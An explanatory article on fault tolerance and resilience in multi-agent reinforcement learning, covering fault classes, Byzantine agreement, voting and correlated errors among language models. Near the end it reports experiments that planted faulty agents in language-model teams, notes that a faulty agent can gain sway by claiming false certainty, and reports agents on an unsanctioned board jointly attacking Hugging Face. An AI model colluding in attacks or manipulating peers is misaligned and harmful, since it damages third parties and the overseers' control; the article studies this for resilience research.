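# Keeping a team of learning agents working when some of its members change: fault tolerance for multi-agent reinforcement learning

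## Teams of learning agents and the ways a member can change

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward that measures how well the action went, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning extends the method to several programs in one environment, and engineers hope to use it for warehouse robots, automated factories and self-driving cars. Researchers usually train all the members of a cooperative team together and then test the team with those same members. Outside the laboratory, hardware breaks, operators install new software and intruders take over devices, so some members may stop behaving as they did in training while the rest carry on. Phan (2023), in *Emergence and Resilience in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a dissertation at LMU Munich, calls this a *partial change* and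 looks for ways to prepare a team for it.

### A factory with narrow belts

*Learning and Testing Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Phan, Gabor and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a simulated factory. Machines of several types stand in a 5 × 5 grid. Each agent carries a job of four random tasks, sorted into two buckets, and every task needs a machine of a particular type. All agents start at an entry on the left and have to leave by an exit on the right. At each time step, an agent moves north, south, west or east, joins the queue of the machine where it stands, or does nothing, and each machine processes one agent from its queue. Conveyor belts connect the machines and run in both directions, but agents have to avoid each other except at certain hubs, where they can occupy the same spot.

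An *agent* in this field is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose, $\pi_i(a_i \mid \tau_i)$, which gives the probability that agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ after the history $\tau_i$ of its own observations and actions. In the factory, that history is fairly limited because an agent can see where the others are but not which tasks they still have to do.

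The team earns +1 for every finished task and +1 whenever an agent with no tasks left reaches the exit. It loses 0.1 at every step for each agent that is not yet done. Every agent receives the same number, whoever earned it, and this *common reward* is what makes the task fully cooperative. Learning aims at the *return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

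Phan and colleagues set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.95, so a reward twenty steps away counts for about a third of its full value. Before discounting, four agents score 20 points minus their time penalties if they finish everything, and −20 if they finish nothing in the 50 steps of an episode.

One agent can cause most of that difference. If it stops on the belt that leads in from the entry, nobody behind it reaches a machine. *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition* (Phan, Belzner and colleagues, 2021) uses this blockade as the worst case to work out what a four-agent team could still achieve. Its version of the factory also comes with sixteen agents, a milder time penalty of 0.01 and a field of view of 5 × 5 cells. The blocking agent loses as much reward as everyone else, but this shared loss gives no protection if the agent's policy has stopped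 responding to reward.

### How a team learns

One central program could in principle choose every agent's action. With six actions per agent, it would have to choose among 1,296 combinations at every step for four agents and about 2.8 trillion for sixteen. Finding the best joint policy when agents see only part of the situation is NEXP-complete, so no general algorithm can solve it in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Phan adds that a central controller limits privacy and resilience. Researchers therefore settle for approximate policies that each agent can run by itself, and they differ over how much information to use during learning.

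*Independent learning* uses the least. Each agent runs an ordinary single-agent method and treats its teammates as part of the environment. In independent Q-learning, agent $i$ keeps an estimate $\hat{Q}_i(z_i, a_i)$ of the return it can expect after action $a_i$ on observation $z_i$, and corrects it after every step:

$$\hat{Q}_i(z_i,a_i) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\hat{Q}_i(z_i,a_i) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}_i(z_i',a')\right]$$

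Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $z_i'$ is the next observation. The method scales well because no agent considers joint actions. Its weakness is that the teammates are also learning, so each agent's environment keeps changing as it updates its estimate, and the usual convergence guarantees no longer hold.

Training mostly happens in a simulator, where the full state and every agent's actions are available. *Centralised training with decentralised execution* uses this information to train a central value function, which guides the individual policies. After training, engineers discard the value function, and each agent acts only on its own observations.

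A common reward still leaves the problem of credit. When the team scores a point, which of the sixteen agents helped? *Value decomposition* deals with this by splitting the team's expected return into one value per agent. In the simplest form, the value decomposition network, the split is a plain sum:

$$\hat{Q}(\tau, a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{Q}_i(\tau_i, a_i)$$

Training fits the sum to the team's return, and the individual terms are learned as a by-product. If each agent picks the action with the highest value in its own term, the sum is at its highest too, so there is no need to search through the joint actions. A sum also works for any number of agents.

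The drawback is that a sum of individual values cannot represent how the value of one agent's action depends on what another does. Suppose two agents stand at opposite ends of a narrow belt, and each can enter or wait. The outcome is worth 1 if exactly one enters and 0 otherwise. In any sum of individual values, the two outcomes where exactly one agent enters must have the same combined total as the two where both enter or both wait, but the true totals are 2 and 0.

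### Why teammates overfit to one another

Teams often learn to manage the belt anyway, through habit. If agent A happens to enter a little more often than it waits, agent B learns that waiting brings more reward. B then waits more, which makes entering even more rewarding for A, and the pair settles on "A goes first". The opposite rule would be equally good, and a training run with a different random start may well produce it. If A from one run is then paired with B from the other, and each has learned to give way, both wait forever.

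This is ordinary machine-learning overfitting, with teammates as the narrow training data. The value of an action for agent $i$ is an expectation over what all the other agents will do, and agent $i$ trains with only one set of them. Its policy is therefore at best a good response to those particular partners. If one of them is replaced, the values behind the policy are wrong, possibly in situations that were absent from the neural network's training.

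In their 2020 factory experiments, Phan and colleagues found that agents from ordinary cooperative training can fail when some teammates are replaced, which they attributed to overfitting. Some of their tests included no hostile agents and simply combined half of a team from one training run with half from another. Independent learners did poorly even in these mixed teams. Agents trained with QMIX, a value decomposition that replaces the sum of the agents' values with a more flexible learned function, did better. The independent learners' low scores may partly reflect poor training, since they progressed slowly with four agents and learned nothing useful with eight. Still, a training curve measures success only with familiar partners, so it does not reveal this weakness.

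### Disturbances outside and inside the team

Phan separates *external disturbances*, which occur in the environment regardless of what the agents do, from *internal disturbances*, which the agents' behaviour causes directly. His example of an external disturbance is an earthquake, and a machine losing power in the factory would be another. An agent that halts on a belt is an internal disturbance.

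Whether a fault is internal or external depends on what counts as the system. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which set out the vocabulary that much of computer engineering uses for faults, defines both terms relative to the system's boundary. The halted agent is inside the factory team but is part of the environment for each of its teammates, which is how independent learning treats it. Methods that harden a single program against a harsh environment therefore apply up to a point, but they run into difficulty because this part of the environment moves about and reacts.

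A disturbance from outside can also cause one within the group. Goodrich, Leaf and colleagues (2023), in *The Resilience Game*, consider groups whose members have partly different goals. An outside shock may lower the payoff of some members, giving them a reason to change their behaviour, which disrupts the rest. A common reward removes that motive, because no member can gain at the team's expense. Partial changes in a cooperative team must have other causes, and Phan names updates, manipulation and flaws.

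An *update* replaces an agent's software with a new version. In their 2021 paper, Phan and colleagues also count temporary replacement by another version during maintenance. *Manipulation* means that somebody deliberately alters an agent's behaviour, for instance by breaking into it. *Flaws* are unintended defects in hardware or software. The 2020 paper listed only flaws and attacks. With updates added, agents are supposed to cooperate with a newcomer that works properly and limit the damage from one that does not, although both may look equally strange to them at first.

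Avizienis and colleagues distinguish a *fault*, the cause of the problem, from an *error*, the wrong state it produces in the system, and from a *failure*, the moment when the service the user receives deviates from the correct one. A bug in an agent's navigation code is a fault, and it stays dormant until the agent takes the route that triggers it. The halted agent on the belt is the error, and the unfinished jobs are the failure. Many errors never cause a failure. When an agent halts in a hub, where others can pass, the team loses little beyond that agent's own work.

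The same authors call an internal fault that lets an external one do harm a *vulnerability*. From a single agent's viewpoint, overfitting matches this description well. An agent's habit of always giving way does no harm among the teammates it trained with, but it causes a deadlock as soon as one of them changes.

### The fault classes of distributed computing

Researchers in distributed computing, the study of computers that work together over a network, classify faulty components by how they behave, regardless of the cause. The usual classes apply to the factory as follows.

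| Fault class | Behaviour of the component | Example in the factory | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | Stops and does nothing more | An agent's motor dies on a belt | Flaw, or an attack that switches the agent off |
| Omission | Leaves out some of its actions or messages | An agent sometimes fails to join a queue | Flaw |
| Timing | Does the right thing too early or too late | A new version decides more slowly and reaches a hub after the gap has closed | Update or flaw |
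| Byzantine | May do anything, including sending different false messages to different receivers | An agent drives to wherever it obstructs the others most | Manipulation, or a flaw in a learned policy |

Each class includes the ones above it. A crash is an omission that never ends, an omitted answer is one that comes infinitely late, and a Byzantine component may do any of these things. The term "Byzantine" comes from a thought experiment about Byzantine generals, some of them traitors, who must agree on a plan by messenger.

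A conventional program with a bug often just stops, but a neural network always produces some action, and that action could be almost anything when the observation is unlike anything in its training data. A broken camera can therefore turn a sound policy into a Byzantine component, even though no one intends to harm the team.

The order of faults from mild to severe also has to be reconsidered when the components take up space. Computers on a network can often work around one that has crashed and stopped sending messages, but a crashed factory agent still takes up room on the belt. The worst case in the four-agent factory is a blocked entry, which an agent can cause just by standing still in the wrong place. The mildest class of fault can therefore do as much damage there as the most severe.

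Faults also differ in duration. A *transient* fault passes on its own, as when a sensor is briefly blinded by bright light, while a *permanent* fault lasts until somebody repairs it. Similarly, an update is a permanent change, and a stand-in during maintenance is a temporary one. Short faults can have long effects here. An agent that freezes for ten steps loses a fifth of the episode, and the queue behind it takes more time to clear.

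A well-made update fits none of the four classes, because they all assume that the component departs from its specification. Suppose a new version of agent A does everything its designers asked, completing its jobs faster than the old version and passing every test, but waits at narrow belts where the old version went first. Agent B still waits too, and the team stops. The rule "A goes first" was never written down, since it arose in training and existed only in the networks' weights. Avizienis and colleagues allow for such a case, because they recognize that a service can fail when the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. They also treat every modification during use as development, which can go wrong like any other development. The fault is then in the unwritten part of the specification, and examining the new agent alone will not find it.

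### Robustness, resilience, fault tolerance and graceful degradation

These words overlap in ordinary use, and researchers have not kept them apart either. Phan defines resilience broadly, as the ability to withstand external and internal disturbances. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, complain that the field often treats resilience and robustness as one thing, and they give each its own formula. *Robustness* is the return that a team's policy $\pi$ achieves while the disturbance $u$ is going on:

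$$J_{\text{rob}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u,\,s_0}\big[\,G_0 \mid \pi, u\,\big]$$

*Resilience* is the return from the moment $t_u$ at which the disturbance has left the system in some damaged state $s_u$, with no further disturbance after that:

$$J_{\text{res}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u,\,s_u}\big[\,G_{t_u} \mid \pi\,\big]$$

Both formulas average the return $G$ over all the disturbances under consideration and over a set of starting states, which are the normal states $s_0$ in the first formula and the damaged states $s_u$ in the second. In the factory, robustness measures how many jobs get done while an agent stands on the belt, and resilience measures how quickly the team clears the jam once that agent moves again. A team can have one without the other. Li and colleagues describe some policies that recover well from unusual starting states but fail under constant noise, and others that tolerate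 the noise but fail when they start from an unusual state.

By this standard, Phan and colleagues measured robustness, because their misbehaving agents stay in the team for the whole episode. But the stricter definition also has a gap, because it assumes that the disturbance ends and the old policies resume, which never happens after a permanent fault or an update.

Other definitions allow a team to recover while the disturbance continues. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) describes resilience as the capacity to anticipate, absorb, recover from and adapt to a disturbance, and robustness as resisting change without reorganisation. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) compares a disturbed run with an undisturbed one and marks the onset, the lowest point and the end of the recovery. This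 method does not require the disturbance to stop, so a team that reroutes its jobs around a dead agent would show a recovery.

Recovery can be defined in different ways, and Goodrich and colleagues list several traditions. *Engineering resilience* means keeping a desired property, such as a level of performance, or returning to a desired state. *Switching resilience* lets the system settle into a new stable state, and the *viability* approach requires only that it stay within certain bounds. *Ecological resilience* means that the system keeps its identity, which suits predators and prey better than production lines. The engineering definition is the natural one for a factory. Under this definition, a resilient team keeps an acceptable level of performance after a disturbance or returns to it, and someone has to decide what level is acceptable.

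*Fault tolerance* is a narrower and stricter idea, which Avizienis and colleagues define as avoiding service failures in the presence of faults. They distinguish it from preventing, removing and forecasting faults, and from maintenance, which needs someone from outside, such as a repairman. A factory that still delivers every job with one agent dead is fault-tolerant in the full sense. If four agents each carry their own job, another agent would have to take over the dead one's tasks, which the rules of the simulation do not provide for.

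The more modest aim is *graceful degradation*, in which the team loses performance roughly in proportion to the damage but does not collapse. If one of the four agents breaks down and the other three finish, the factory has completed three of its four jobs. Phan and colleagues count this as a full success for those three, because they measure completion only among the agents that still work properly.

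### What a designer has to settle first

Phan concedes that no designer can prepare a team for every way a member might change. The choice of which changes to cover matters more because protection against one does not carry over to another. Li and colleagues ran 82,620 experiments with robot hands, quadrotor swarms, traffic control and voltage control, testing thirteen kinds of disturbance. Policies that withstood noise in all agents' actions could still fail when a single agent's observations were noisy. Teams that cooperated well under normal conditions also tended to withstand mild disturbances, but this link weakened as the disturbances grew. Even when the researchers disturbed a single agent's actions, its original policy kept a weight of 80 per cent, so a fully replaced agent is a harder case than any they tested.

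Preparing a team takes more work when more of its members can change at once. In a sixteen-agent factory with four changed agents, each remaining member could face 1,365 different groups of changed teammates. Methods based on replication and voting work only up to a fixed share of faulty members. Several agents are more likely to fail together if they run copies of the same network, because an input that makes one copy fail will make the others fail too, and operators usually install an update on many machines at a time. Li and colleagues found that parameter sharing, the common practice of giving all agents the same network, can reduce robustness.

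What the team should learn to do depends on how long a fault lasts. Waiting makes sense if a stopped agent will move again in three steps, but it is a serious mistake if the agent never will. Both cases look the same at the start, so a policy needs some memory of how long the agent has been stopped, and the designer has to include both short and long faults in training or testing.

Changed agents also differ in the information they have. Li and colleagues tested agents that act at random, agents that take whichever action does the most immediate harm, and agents that have learned over many episodes how to do damage. Some of their attacks on observations also use the inner workings of the victim's network, which an intruder would have to steal first. In the 2020 factory, Phan and colleagues let only the harmful agents tell which agents were on their side. An agent that freezes at a random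 moment may be anywhere in the grid, and its teammates can often go around it, but one that has learned to do harm can head straight for the entry belt and stay there.

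## Replication and voting: how many faulty members a team can absorb

One agent on the entry belt can stop the whole factory because everything further down the line depends on it. Computer engineers have long had the same problem with single machines, and their standard remedy is to run several copies and compare the answers. They can calculate exactly how many faulty copies such a system can withstand, but the calculation relies on assumptions, only some of which hold for a team of learning robots.

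### Making several computers act as one

Schneider's *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (1990) explains the method, called *state-machine replication*. A state machine here is a program that stores values and changes them only when it receives a command. The sequence of commands completely determines its output, regardless of time or other activity in the system.

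Suppose the factory has a dispatcher, a program that decides which agent may enter a narrow belt next. Engineers can replicate it as follows:

1. They install the dispatcher on several computers and start every copy in the same state.
2. Each agent sends its request to all the copies.
3. The copies process the requests in the same order. Every request carries a number, and a copy holds a request back until no request with a lower number can still arrive.
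4. Each copy sends its answer, and the agent follows the answer that most copies gave.

Working copies can contradict each other if they process requests in different orders. Two agents may ask for the belt at nearly the same moment, and if one copy receives agent 1's request first and another receives agent 2's first, they will grant the belt to different agents.

A system needs $2f+1$ copies to tolerate up to $f$ Byzantine ones, so that the sound copies, of which there are at least $f+1$, always form a majority. That means three copies for one fault and five for two. If a faulty copy stops and the others can tell, which Schneider calls a *fail-stop* failure, $f+1$ copies are enough because every answer that arrives is correct.

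Schneider has the agent that asked the question count the replies and accept an answer once $f+1$ copies have sent it, because a separate vote counter would be a new single point of failure. If the agent's counting is broken, the agent was already faulty, and the dispatcher is no less reliable than before.

### Why three members cannot agree when one of them lies

Voting works only if the copies start from the same input, and a faulty sender can give different inputs to different copies. Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), asked how many members a group needs to prevent this. In their story of the Byzantine generals, a commander sends an order to the other generals, his lieutenants, and may himself be a traitor. A solution has to meet two conditions:

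- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sent.

Three participants cannot do this if one of them is a traitor. Suppose agent A tells agents B and C whether a belt is open or blocked, and B and C compare what they heard. Suppose also that A is sound and tells both of them "open", but C is a traitor and tells B that A said "blocked". The second condition requires B to go by "open", because A is sound.

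Now suppose that A is faulty and tells B "open" but C "blocked". C truthfully passes on "blocked" to B. B has received exactly the same messages as before, so it must again act on "open". By the same reasoning, C must act on "blocked", which it heard directly from A. Two sound agents now act on opposite reports, which breaks the first condition. Further rounds of messages do not help if A keeps telling B "open" and C "blocked". Lamport and his colleagues warn that informal arguments about such algorithms often go wrong, and they refer to an earlier paper for the rigorous proof.

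The result extends to larger groups. If some method let $3f$ members tolerate $f$ traitors, three generals could use it by each simulating $f$ members. A single traitor among the three would control only $f$ simulated members, so the method would still work, which contradicts the result for three generals. A group therefore needs at least $3f+1$ members to tolerate $f$ traitors.

With four members, a simple procedure works. A sends its report to B, C and D. Each of them passes on what it received to the other two, then takes the majority of its three values. If D is faulty, B has the true report from A, the same report from C and a false one from D, so the majority is the true report. If A is faulty and sends three different reports, B, C and D all end up with the same three values and no majority, but they can still act alike by using the same default.

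For larger groups, the procedure calls itself recursively, and the number of messages grows quickly. Lamport and colleagues put it at up to $(n-1)(n-2)\cdots(n-f-1)$ for $n$ members, of which $f$ may be faulty. A sixteen-agent team would need about 3.6 million messages for a single report to withstand five faulty members, although bundling messages would reduce the count.

Requiring only approximate agreement does not reduce the share of loyal members needed. "The Byzantine Generals Problem" proves that more than two-thirds of the generals must still be loyal even if they only have to attack within ten minutes of one another. This matters for robots, which mostly exchange estimates such as positions and distances. Methods for filtering such estimates are part of protecting learning.

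Agents can still agree on a false report. If A's camera is broken, the procedure only ensures that all sound agents use the same wrong value. The remedy is to have several sensors. With $2f+1$ readings and at most $f$ faulty sensors, Schneider recommends the median, because it is always either a sound reading or between two sound readings.

### What signatures and time limits change

In the three-agent case, B cannot tell whether A or C is lying. Digital signatures remove the doubt, because nobody can forge a sound member's signature and anyone can check it. If A signs "open" for B and "blocked" for C, B and C can show each other the signed messages, see that A is faulty, and apply a fixed rule, such as treating the belt as blocked. Lamport and colleagues show that with signatures the sound members can agree however many members are faulty. Agreement is only meaningful between at least two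 sound members, so the minimum team size with $f$ faulty members is $f+2$.

Signatures do not change the $2f+1$ bound for outputs, because if most copies of the dispatcher compute a wrong answer, they can still sign it properly.

Signatures do relax the demands on the network, which helps robots with short-range radio. Without them, the procedure of Lamport and colleagues needs a direct link between every pair in a group of exactly $3f+1$ members, and a broken link counts toward the limit of $f$ faults just as a faulty member does. With signatures, the non-faulty members only need to be able to reach each other through other non-faulty members.

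All these procedures also require members to notice when a message is missing, or a faulty agent could hold up the decision by staying silent. In practice, a member waits for a fixed time and then assumes that nothing was sent. This requires clocks that roughly agree and an upper limit on message delays. Without such a limit, members cannot tell a slow member from a stopped one. Schneider cites a 1985 proof by Fischer and colleagues that no deterministic procedure can then guarantee agreement, even if only one member could fail, and only by halting.

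Designs for unreliable networks get around this by keeping the sound copies consistent even when messages are late, and needing punctual messages only to make progress. To tolerate $f$ faulty copies, they need $3f+1$ in total, even with signatures. With $n$ copies, a member can wait for only $n-f$ replies, since the other $f$ may never come. The missing replies may be from copies that are sound but slow, so up to $f$ of the replies received may be false. The true replies are sure to outnumber the false ones only if $n-2f > f$, that is, $n > 3f$.

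| What the group needs | Assumptions | Members required | Faults that 16 members absorb |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct output | Faulty copies stop, and the others can tell | $f+1$ | 15 |
| A correct majority of outputs | Faulty copies may output anything; all copies get the same input | $2f+1$ | 7 |
| The same message accepted by all sound members | No signatures; limited delays | $3f+1$ | 5 |
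| The same message accepted by all sound members | Signatures; limited delays | $f+2$ | 14 |
| The same message accepted by all sound members | Signatures; delays without a known limit; decisions may come late | $3f+1$ | 5 |

### What a team of robots can vote on

A learned policy can serve as a state machine if all its copies receive the same observations and, where the policy chooses at random, the same random numbers. This is feasible inside a single robot, where three computers can run the same network on the same camera images and the motors can follow the action that at least two of them choose. This protects the robot against a broken computer, but not against a broken camera or a flaw in the network.

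Teammates are not copies in this sense, even if they run the same network, because two agents at opposite ends of a belt see different things and should act differently. If twelve of sixteen agents choose to move east, that is no reason for the other four to do the same.

A vote among teammates makes sense when the question has one answer for all of them, such as whether a machine has lost power, which agent enters the belt first or who takes over a dead agent's jobs. Voting on who goes first would also replace the habit the agents learned in training with an explicit rule, so an updated agent could join without causing a deadlock, provided it follows the vote. None of the six actions in the factory of Phan and colleagues sends a message, so a designer would first have to give the agents a way to communicate.

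Even a unanimous decision may have no effect on the faulty agent. Schneider discusses this problem for *actuators*, the devices that carry out a computer's decisions. An aircraft can have $2f+1$ actuators on one wing flap, built so that the flap moves in the direction most of them push. This works because all the actuators act on the same flap. In the factory, each agent's motors move only its own body, so the working agents cannot use theirs to move one that has stopped.

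Another of Schneider's examples is even closer to the blocked belt. A program gets exclusive use of a resource and then halts without giving it back, so the others wait forever. His remedy is a time limit, after which the system takes the resource back and gives it to the next program in the queue. The factory's dispatcher could likewise declare the belt free after ten steps, but the halted robot would still be standing on it, and voting cannot move a robot that is in the way.

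Schneider would also disable a faulty device where possible, for instance by opening a valve so that a hydraulic actuator exerts no pressure, though he notes that the valve may fail too. On a belt, disabling the motor is the wrong remedy, because an agent without power blocks the way. The team needs a second route or some means of towing the agent away, and voting can only help it choose between them.

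Some systems use just two copies and stop when they disagree. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), mention the slat and flap control of the Airbus A310, which disconnects itself if its two programs differ by too much, and Swedish railway signals, which turn red. These systems can stop safely without identifying which copy is wrong, because the aircraft has backup procedures and a train can wait. A factory agent could use the same method only where it can stop without blocking the others, such as at a hub.

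### When the copies share a flaw

The bound of $2f+1$ holds for any $f$ faults, but it says nothing about how likely it is that more than $f$ copies fail. Designers often estimate this by assuming that the copies fail independently. Suppose each copy gives a wrong answer with probability 0.05. A majority of three is wrong if two or three copies are, which has the probability

$$3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3 = 0.00725$$

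Voting has made the system about seven times as reliable as a single copy. Now suppose the copies also share a flaw, such as an unfamiliar kind of image that the network misreads, and this flaw strikes all three at once with probability 0.02:

$$0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.00725 \approx 0.027$$

A single copy would now fail with probability 0.069, so voting reduces the failure probability only by a factor of about 2.5. With five copies, the failure probability would be about 0.0012 if they failed independently, but it is 0.021 with the shared flaw, and no number of copies can bring it below 0.02.

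*Odds Law*, a 2026 paper on how groups of problem-solvers become reliable, states the general rule. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the majority is wrong approaches the probability that a shared cause has made each voter more likely to be wrong than right. A milder shared cause, which leaves each voter right more often than not, only slows the improvement down. *Odds Law* (2026) also gives a formula for how many independent voters a group of $n$ is worth if their errors have correlation $\gamma$:

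$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

With a correlation of 0.1, the share of votes varies around its average about as much with a thousand voters as with ten independent ones. This comparison does not give the error rate directly. In the example with the shared flaw, the correlation between two copies' failures is about 0.28, so by the same measure even an unlimited number of copies would be equivalent to fewer than four independent ones.

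The obvious countermeasure is *design diversity*, in which separate teams write different programs for the same task. Engineers call this *N-version programming*. It assumes that people who work separately make different mistakes, and Knight and Leveson tested that assumption.

The researchers had 27 students at two American universities write a program from the same specification without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same mistakes from every version. The researchers then ran all the versions on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

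Of the 27 programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9 per cent of cases, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, and eight failed together in two of those. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on a software-engineering blog. Knight and Leveson's own statistical test rejected independence by a huge margin.

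About half of the faults they found involved two or more programs. For example, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact mathematics but can differ in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one student also forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. People seem to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem even when they work alone.

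An ambiguous specification could also produce shared mistakes, as critics of such experiments often suggest. Knight and Leveson thought this unlikely in their case because an earlier experiment had already exposed the ambiguities. They acknowledge that their result comes from one short program written by students. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds that some of the attacks misstated what the two researchers had done. Knight and Leveson concluded that several versions may still be more reliable than one, but less so than the assumption of independence predicts.

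Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, programs that use a language model to write software. For *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), they produced 69 versions from the original specification, using 23 language models and three programming languages. Shape of Code compared the number of inputs on which at least two versions failed with the number that independence would predict:

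| Programs | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal (1986) | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, Pascal (2026) | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, Python (2026) | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, Rust (2026) | 6 | 424 |

The AI agents' programs failed together less often than the students' did, but in Pascal and Rust they still failed together about 70 times as often as predicted. Changing the programming language made almost no difference to the observed numbers. Voting among three versions still improved reliability on average, though the shared mistakes reduced the benefit.

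Diversity has another drawback for learned policies. An engineer could train three controllers for the same robot from different random starts and let them vote on each action. Even if none is faulty, they may disagree about which robot goes first at a narrow belt, and the majority might follow a convention that the robot's teammates do not share. Either order can be right, whereas the launch decision in Knight and Leveson's experiment had only one right answer. Diverse networks are therefore easier to use for questions of fact, such as whether the belt is occupied, than for choosing actions.

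### Shared errors among language models

Large language models can be used to test whether different developers build systems with different flaws. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, whereas choosing at random among the wrong answers would have produced about 13 per cent. In another collection of 71 models, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choice.

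Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even across different companies and architectures. This makes it harder to choose models for a voting group, because the most accurate ones also tend to make the same errors. The study does not show that two more accurate models fail together more often overall, since each makes fewer errors.

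The pattern also appears in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula above, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people are equivalent to about two.

With errors this similar, a vote can be worse than trusting the best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models answered 84.3 per cent of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent correctly. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually picked the same wrong option, so they often outvoted the few that were right. To rely on the best model instead,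 a designer would need to know in advance which one it is.

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) measured how strongly errors are correlated between models from different families. With correlations in that range and members that are right 80 per cent of the time, it estimates that a majority vote among infinitely many members would still make 21 to 90 per cent as many errors as a single member.

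Asking one model many times has a similar limit. According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), as the number of samples grows, the accuracy of the most common answer approaches the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is correct. Repetition therefore corrects occasional errors, but not those where the wrong answer is the model's most likely one. Voting among copies of one learned policy would have the same limit if each copy sampled its actions, because all the copies would sample from the same probabilities.

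### Language-model teams with a faulty member

Researchers have also put faulty members into teams of language models that work together by exchanging messages. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, tested six such systems on programming, arithmetic, translation and text evaluation. Without telling the other agents, they made one agent in each system faulty, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made inconspicuous errors or by inserting errors directly into its messages.

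The damage depended on how the team was organised. In linear teams, where each agent passes its work to the next, performance fell by 23.7 per cent. It fell by 10.5 per cent in flat teams, where all agents talk to each other, and by 5.5 per cent in hierarchical teams, where some agents discuss the task and a superior decides. The researchers attribute the hierarchy's advantage to the superior, which can compare several versions of the answer and reject a bad one, whereas a linear team has only one version.

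This resembles voting with a single voter, and it has the same weak point. In the hierarchical systems, the faulty agent was always a debater or a solver, never the judge or critic at the end. The experiment therefore shows how well a sound judge contains a faulty subordinate, but not what happens if the judge is faulty. Each structure was represented by only two systems, so other differences between them may also have contributed to the results. The models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are also old by now.

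The loss also depended heavily on the type of task. Programming lost the most, at 22.6 per cent, and translation lost only 4.7 per cent. A single wrong line can make a program useless, but a translation with one clumsy phrase is still mostly right. The factory, with its single entry belt, is more like programming in this respect. Huang and colleagues recovered up to 96.4 per cent of the lost performance in the two most vulnerable systems by encouraging agents to challenge the messages they received and adding an inspector to correct them. An inspector can rewrite a faulty message before it does harm, but nothing equivalent can be done for a robot that has already stopped on a belt.

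The bound of $3f+1$ is for a guarantee against anything the traitors might do, so a team with more traitors than it allows can still withstand the particular attacks used in a test. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that language-model teams often kept working with more than a third of their members malicious, and with up to six out of seven on school mathematics problems. An agent solving such a problem can redo the calculation itself and ignore six wrong answers, whereas a loyal lieutenant cannot work out for himself what the commander ordered.

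Members who cannot check a claim are in the same position as the lieutenants. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) found that earlier methods for such teams failed completely under Byzantine faults. Some of those methods give more weight to agents that report high confidence, so a faulty agent can gain influence just by claiming to be certain. In the paper's own method, the receiver judges each message and filters out the least credible ones.

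A fault budget also has to cover the number of members that may become faulty at once. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined a real case for the evaluation organisation METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to the summary in Greenblatt (2026), about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents on an unsanctioned message board joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. That is a larger share than either majority voting or unsigned agreement can tolerate.

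## What animal groups and robot swarms show about failing members

Ant colonies and bee swarms survive without a fault budget or signed messages, although their members die or misbehave all the time. Phan considers swarms, flocks and herds resilient because they continue to exist when a few members are lost or mutate, and he wants artificial teams to be equally resilient.

A factory has to meet a higher standard than survival. A colony can survive a week of collecting half its usual food, but a production line running at half speed is a serious problem. Loss and mutation also cause different problems, because a mutated member stays in the group and behaves differently. Biologists have tested how groups cope with each and found mechanisms that have little in common.

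### Idle ants as a reserve

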